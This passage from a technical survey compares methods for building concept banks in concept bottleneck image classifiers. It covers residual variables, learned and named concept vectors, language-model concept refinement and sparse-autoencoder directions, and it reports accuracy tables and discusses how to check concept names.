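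The size of the residual also affects whether correcting concepts improves predictions. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) kept 22 of CUB's 112 concepts and added a residual of either 20 or 500 unnamed variables. Correcting the concepts still improved predictions with 20 variables, but with 500 and no special training, correcting any number of concepts hardly changed accuracy.

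Their remedy lets a correction to a concept change the unnamed variables as well. The model treats both as jointly normally distributed and learns how they vary together. For one concept and one unnamed variable, the rule is

change in the variable = (covariance / variance of the concept) × correction

If a concept score has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with an unnamed variable, raising the score by 2 raises the unnamed variable by 1. An additional training loss penalises wrong labels predicted when every concept is set to its true value. With 20 unnamed variables, the resulting model reached 68.2% accuracy before any corrections, compared with 49.0% for a similar model without unnamed variables. Its accuracy rose to more than 90% after all 22 corrections. With 500 unnamed variables, the model responded to corrections about as well.

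This is good evidence that corrections can still be useful when a model has a residual, but the result doesn't transfer directly to banks made from words, because the training requires the true concept values for every image. The corrections on CUB also use the voted labels, and a linear classifier given only the 22 true values identifies the species 84.9% of the time.

### Learning the missing vectors and naming them afterwards

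A residual could remain readable if each of its directions had a name. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced Res-CBM, which turns unnamed directions into named concepts one at a time. It starts with a base bank of general visual concepts and ConceptNet terms, and a larger list of candidate concepts made up of nouns and adjectives that people used to describe objects in photographs.

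1. Add a few free vectors with random starting values. For each batch of images, first update the label predictor on the named concepts alone. Then freeze it and update the free vectors and their weights, so that they learn what the named concepts leave out.
2. Remove one free vector and add a new one to the bank, starting from the average of the named concept vectors plus some noise.
3. Train the new vector to improve classification while keeping it close to the candidates.
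4. Repeat until no free vectors remain.

The third step uses the loss

1 − (average of the five highest cosines between the new vector and the candidates)

which is small when the vector lies near several candidate words. With only one candidate instead of five, the vector tended to settle on the first word it came near. The loss pulls the vector towards words but does not force it onto one, so a concept called "rough" may carry information that the word "rough" doesn't account for. By contrast, the learned search of Yan and colleagues replaces each trained vector with the text embedding of a real phrase.

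With a CLIP ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, Res-CBM reached 67.9% accuracy using 372 base concepts and 15 discovered ones, compared with 67.5% for Label-free CBM using 892 concepts and 70.0% for the linear probe. The comparison omits the accuracy of the base bank alone, so it does not show how much the 15 discovered concepts contributed.

Shang and colleagues report accuracy before and after discovery for CUB and five groups of classes from LAD, an image dataset with attribute labels. Accuracy rose from 58.1% to 70.1% on average, and from 79.0% to 89.8% for animals. On CUB, it rose only from 59.9% to 62.4%, while the linear probe reached 72.1%. A list of everyday nouns and adjectives probably contains few words that distinguish similar birds. Shang and colleagues describe finding candidate concepts for fine-grained datasets as an open problem.

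The discovered words can be poor descriptions of what the score detects. "Nectar" helped separate honeybees from dragonflies, but nectar is rarely visible in a photograph, so the score probably responds to flowers.

Liu, Zhang and Gu, in *Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models*, remove the fixed list of candidates. Their Hybrid CBM has a static bank of GPT-3.5's concepts and a dynamic bank of learned vectors, by default of equal size. Training uses the classification loss and three additional ones:

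- The discriminability loss draws each learned vector towards the images and name of one class and away from those of other classes.
- The orthogonality loss penalises overlap between vectors of the same class and between the two banks.
- The alignment loss makes the learned vectors as a group resemble the static concept vectors.

A small language model with the GPT-2 architecture then turns each learned vector into a phrase, such as "yellowish throat". Liu and colleagues trained it on about 1.7 million concepts to reverse CLIP's text encoder. It can produce a phrase for any vector, even one that matches nothing a person could name.

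To check the phrases on CUB, they asked GPT-4o whether the top five concepts for an image were relevant to it. The table gives the percentage judged relevant and the accuracy from a separate comparison of the same losses. Both columns are for the version that selects its static concepts with LaBo's criterion.

| Losses used for the learned vectors | Relevant names (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
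| Classification only | 0.05 | 84.60 |
| With discriminability | 34.8 | 84.36 |
| With orthogonality as well | 34.1 | 84.29 |
| All four | 46.2 | 84.54 |

The share of relevant names rises from almost zero to nearly half, while accuracy stays within 0.3 points. Names for the static concepts, which came from GPT-3.5, were relevant 48.5% of the time, so the learned concepts come close to a low baseline.

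Some of this improvement may come from learned concepts that restate the class name. With the discriminability loss, the average cosine similarity between a class's learned concepts and its name rose from about zero to 0.72. The alignment loss lowered it to 0.40, which is still about twice the 0.19 for static concepts. A vector close to "Laysan albatross" would tend to produce relevant phrases about albatrosses but would explain little about the model's prediction.

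Learned vectors raise accuracy most when the bank is small. With five concepts per class, average accuracy over ten datasets was 83.2% for a fully static bank, 84.5% when one fifth of the concepts were learned, and 86.8% when all were learned. The linear probe reached 87.1%.

### Asking for concepts that separate confused classes

A language model can also supply the missing concepts if it receives a more specific question. ESCHER, the system in Sehgal, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Visual Concept Library using Vision-Language Critics*, finds out which classes a model confuses and asks how to tell them apart:

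1. GPT-3.5 writes an initial list of concepts for each class, and a CBM learns to use them.
2. The CBM scores a set of images. ESCHER counts how often two classes appear together among the top three predictions for an image.
3. It samples up to 50 of the most confused pairs, with a penalty for pairs it has already tried.
4. For each pair, the language model receives the two class names, their current concepts and the results of earlier attempts, and proposes new concepts that distinguish them.
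5. The new concepts join the bank, and the process starts again.

For example, a model that confused a male ring-necked pheasant with another bird gained the concept "metallic green head and neck". The vision-language model, which Sehgal and colleagues call a critic, gives feedback as similarity scores between classes. The language model never receives the photographs, so it can still propose a feature that the bird does not have or that the photographs do not show.

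The experiments below ran 60 rounds on top of Yan and colleagues' learned search. For comparison, one version received extra GPT-3.5 concepts without feedback, and another chose its pairs at random and had no record of earlier attempts. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Dataset | Learned search | More concepts | Random pairs | ESCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 63.26 | 66.09 | 82.41 | 83.17 |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.48 | 86.91 | 86.76 | 89.63 |
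| NABirds | 76.58 | 76.28 | 77.29 | 78.21 |
| Stanford Cars | 86.84 | 86.84 | 88.12 | 93.76 |

On CUB, randomly chosen pairs give all but 0.8 points of the 20-point gain, so the gain hardly depends on feedback. Asking how two birds differ seems to produce more useful concepts than asking what each looks like. On Stanford Cars, by contrast, most of the gain disappears when the pairs are random.

The CUB baseline also looks too low. With a smaller CLIP model and concepts from Llama 3.3, the learned search reached 70.9%, and ESCHER raised this to 77.2%. Some of the 20-point gain may therefore come from repairing a badly fitted label predictor, which ESCHER retrains in every round. Sehgal and colleagues also added ESCHER to LaBo with 8 or 16 training images per class, with mixed results.

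ESCHER was also tested directly on incomplete concept lists, using a classifier that has no trained label predictor and scores each class by the average similarity between the image and that class's descriptions. On a flower dataset, deleting three quarters of the initial concepts lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 72.6%. Starting from the reduced list, ESCHER raised accuracy to 83.3%, slightly above the 81.4% it reached from the full list.

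ESCHER keeps the bank's names intact, because the concepts are still ordinary phrases with text-derived vectors. But each round adds concepts and none removes them, so the bank keeps growing. ESCHER is also limited by what CLIP can recognize.

### Taking directions from a sparse autoencoder

All of these repairs start from a list of words. The alternative is to find directions that the backbone already uses and decide afterwards what to call them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, which in its basic form computes

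a = ReLU(Ez + e) and ẑ = Ga

and minimises

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

The matrix G has thousands of columns, each a direction in embedding space. The sum of these directions, weighted by the activations a, approximates z. The penalty keeps most activations at zero, so the network represents each image with only a few directions. Some versions instead keep a fixed number of the largest activations. Training needs no labels or words, and ideally each direction comes to represent one recurring visual pattern.

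*Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) builds a CBM from such directions. It trains the autoencoder on a large general image collection and names each direction after the word whose CLIP text embedding is nearest. A sparse linear layer then predicts the labels from the activations. Every task uses the same directions, and only this layer changes.

Naming each direction after its nearest word takes little compute, but some word is always nearest, even if none fits. The directions come from image embeddings and the words from text embeddings, so the modality gap may also affect which word is nearest.

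In PCBM-ReD, Gong and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder only to group images for a multimodal language model to describe. A second language model rates the resulting phrases from 1 to 10. In their bird example, "white bellies" gets 8, while "aquatic environment" gets 3 because it describes the background. The bank holds the text embeddings of the selected phrases, not the autoencoder's original directions.

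Gong and colleagues compared both methods using a CLIP ResNet-50. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 88.80 | 70.10 | 72.14 |
| Label-free CBM | 86.40 | 65.13 | 62.40 |
| Discover-then-Name | 87.60 | 67.50 | 68.38 |
| PCBM-ReD | 88.61 | 70.03 | 72.01 |

Methods that start from discovered directions outperform Label-free CBM by the widest margin on CUB, where a general language model is most likely to omit the details that matter for classification.

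Gong and colleagues separately tested their selection method by changing only the candidates. Phrases derived from the image encoder gave higher accuracy than WordNet words or phrases a language model generated from memory. Candidates from a different image encoder also lowered accuracy, which supports the idea that a bank should match its backbone.

Thirty-nine volunteers rated PCBM-ReD's explanations as more visible and more descriptive of the image than explanations that used concepts written from memory. The published examples are less consistent. "An animal with a black-tipped tail" is among the top three concepts for both a cock and a Tibetan terrier, and one concept for the passion flower mentions the "Passiflora genus", the flower's scientific name.

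### Adding what the teacher uses and the bank lacks

Discover-then-Name keeps thousands of directions, far more than a person can check. *AnyBottle* selects a small number of directions for each task by comparing the CBM with a more accurate black-box teacher, a two-layer network trained on the same frozen embeddings. The autoencoder supplies 8,192 directions, and a direction's activation in an image is its highest activation in any patch of that image.

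Let Y hold the teacher's outputs, with one row per image and one column per class. Let A hold the activations of the directions selected so far, plus a column of ones. Each round first fits A to the teacher's outputs by least squares and computes what remains:

Ŵ = (AᵀA)⁻¹AᵀY

R = Y − AŴ

R is the part of the teacher's behaviour that the current concepts cannot reproduce. The method takes the images with the largest remainders and compares which patches the teacher and the current CBM rely on. Directions that are active in patches only the teacher uses form a shortlist. Each direction j on it, with activations aⱼ over all images, gets the score

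sⱼ = ‖aⱼᵀR‖ / ‖aⱼ‖

and the highest-scoring one joins the bank. (The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.)

Suppose there are four images and one class, and the remainders are 3, −1, −1 and −1. The current concepts then underestimate the teacher's output for the first image and overestimate it for the other three.

| Direction | Activations | aⱼᵀR | Length of aⱼ | Score |
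|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 4 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Direction A scores highest because it is active only where the CBM performs poorly. Direction C scores zero because the column of ones already accounts for anything constant across images.

After each addition, the method retrains the CBM. It stops when accuracy on held-out images is close enough to the teacher's, progress stalls, no useful candidate remains or it reaches the maximum number of rounds. It then trains the final label predictor on the first k concepts selected, choosing k at random at each training step. The predictor can therefore classify an easy image from a few concepts and use more for a hard one. In one example, it recognised a gorilla with 90% confidence from two concepts but needed 14 to recognise a polar bear with 95% confidence.

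The table gives the number of selected concepts and the difference from the teacher in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the per-class accuracies. The first four datasets are subsets of ImageNet, and ISIC-7 contains images of skin lesions.

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Difference from teacher (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 10 | 34 | +0.3 |
| Dogs-10 | 10 | 37 | −1.8 |
| Machines-15 | 15 | 110 | +0.3 |
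| Mixed-20 | 20 | 76 | −0.3 |
| Flowers-102 | 102 | 166 | +1.1 |
| ISIC-7 | 7 | 447 | −2.2 |

The method also works for text. On a four-topic news dataset, it reached 90.4% accuracy with about 94 concepts, the same as a linear classifier on 31,477 directions. On sentences from medical abstracts, it reached 76.0% with 100 concepts, compared with 73.6% for a linear classifier on 25,893 directions.

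The main benefit of the selection is a smaller bank. When *AnyBottle* picked directions at random, it needed 185 concepts on Imagenette instead of 34 but still came within 0.2 points of the teacher. Random selection clearly failed only on ISIC-7, where it ended 11.7 points below the teacher. These results fit the earlier ones on large random banks.

Selection cannot add a direction that the autoencoder never learned. With an autoencoder trained only on general web images, the ISIC-7 model fell 12.4 points short of its teacher. Training it further on the lesion images narrowed the gap to 2.2 points. For the four datasets other than Imagenette and Dogs-10, the method starts by choosing one direction for each class. On Flowers-102, up to 102 of the 166 concepts may therefore be close to class detectors, which would help accuracy but explain little.

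A bank can also match the teacher closely and still contain incorrect concepts. For example, if the teacher recognises ships by the sea around them, a direction for the sea reduces R and is added to the bank.

### Clear names or a close fit

Whether concepts come from words or from discovered directions, someone has to test that each concept's name matches what its score detects. A concept made from words has a known intended meaning, but its score may not detect it. For a discovered direction, the user has to guess the meaning from what the images that activate it have in common.

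*AnyBottle* tests its names with an automated agent called MAIA, which generates or edits images and checks whether the activation changes. If a direction seems to mean "red flower", for example, the agent can change the colour and keep the shape. This is a much stronger test than finding the nearest word, and it is practical for 34 concepts but hardly for 8,192. MAIA still makes mistakes, such as naming one Imagenette direction after a fuel nozzle at a petrol station when several of the images that activated it seem to show a chainsaw handle. No one has yet checked the agent's names systematically.

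The better choice depends on what the user wants to do. A dermatologist who will correct individual scores needs established terms such as "blue-whitish veil", even if the bank is incomplete, because correcting a score requires knowing what it means. Someone who wants to know what an existing classifier relies on benefits more from discovered directions. One of *AnyBottle*'s concepts for skin lesions is "thin dark body hairs on pale skin", which no expert would list as a diagnostic sign. If the name is right, the classifier may be using something it should ignore. But the images that activate this direction vary considerably, so the name needs testing before anyone acts on it.
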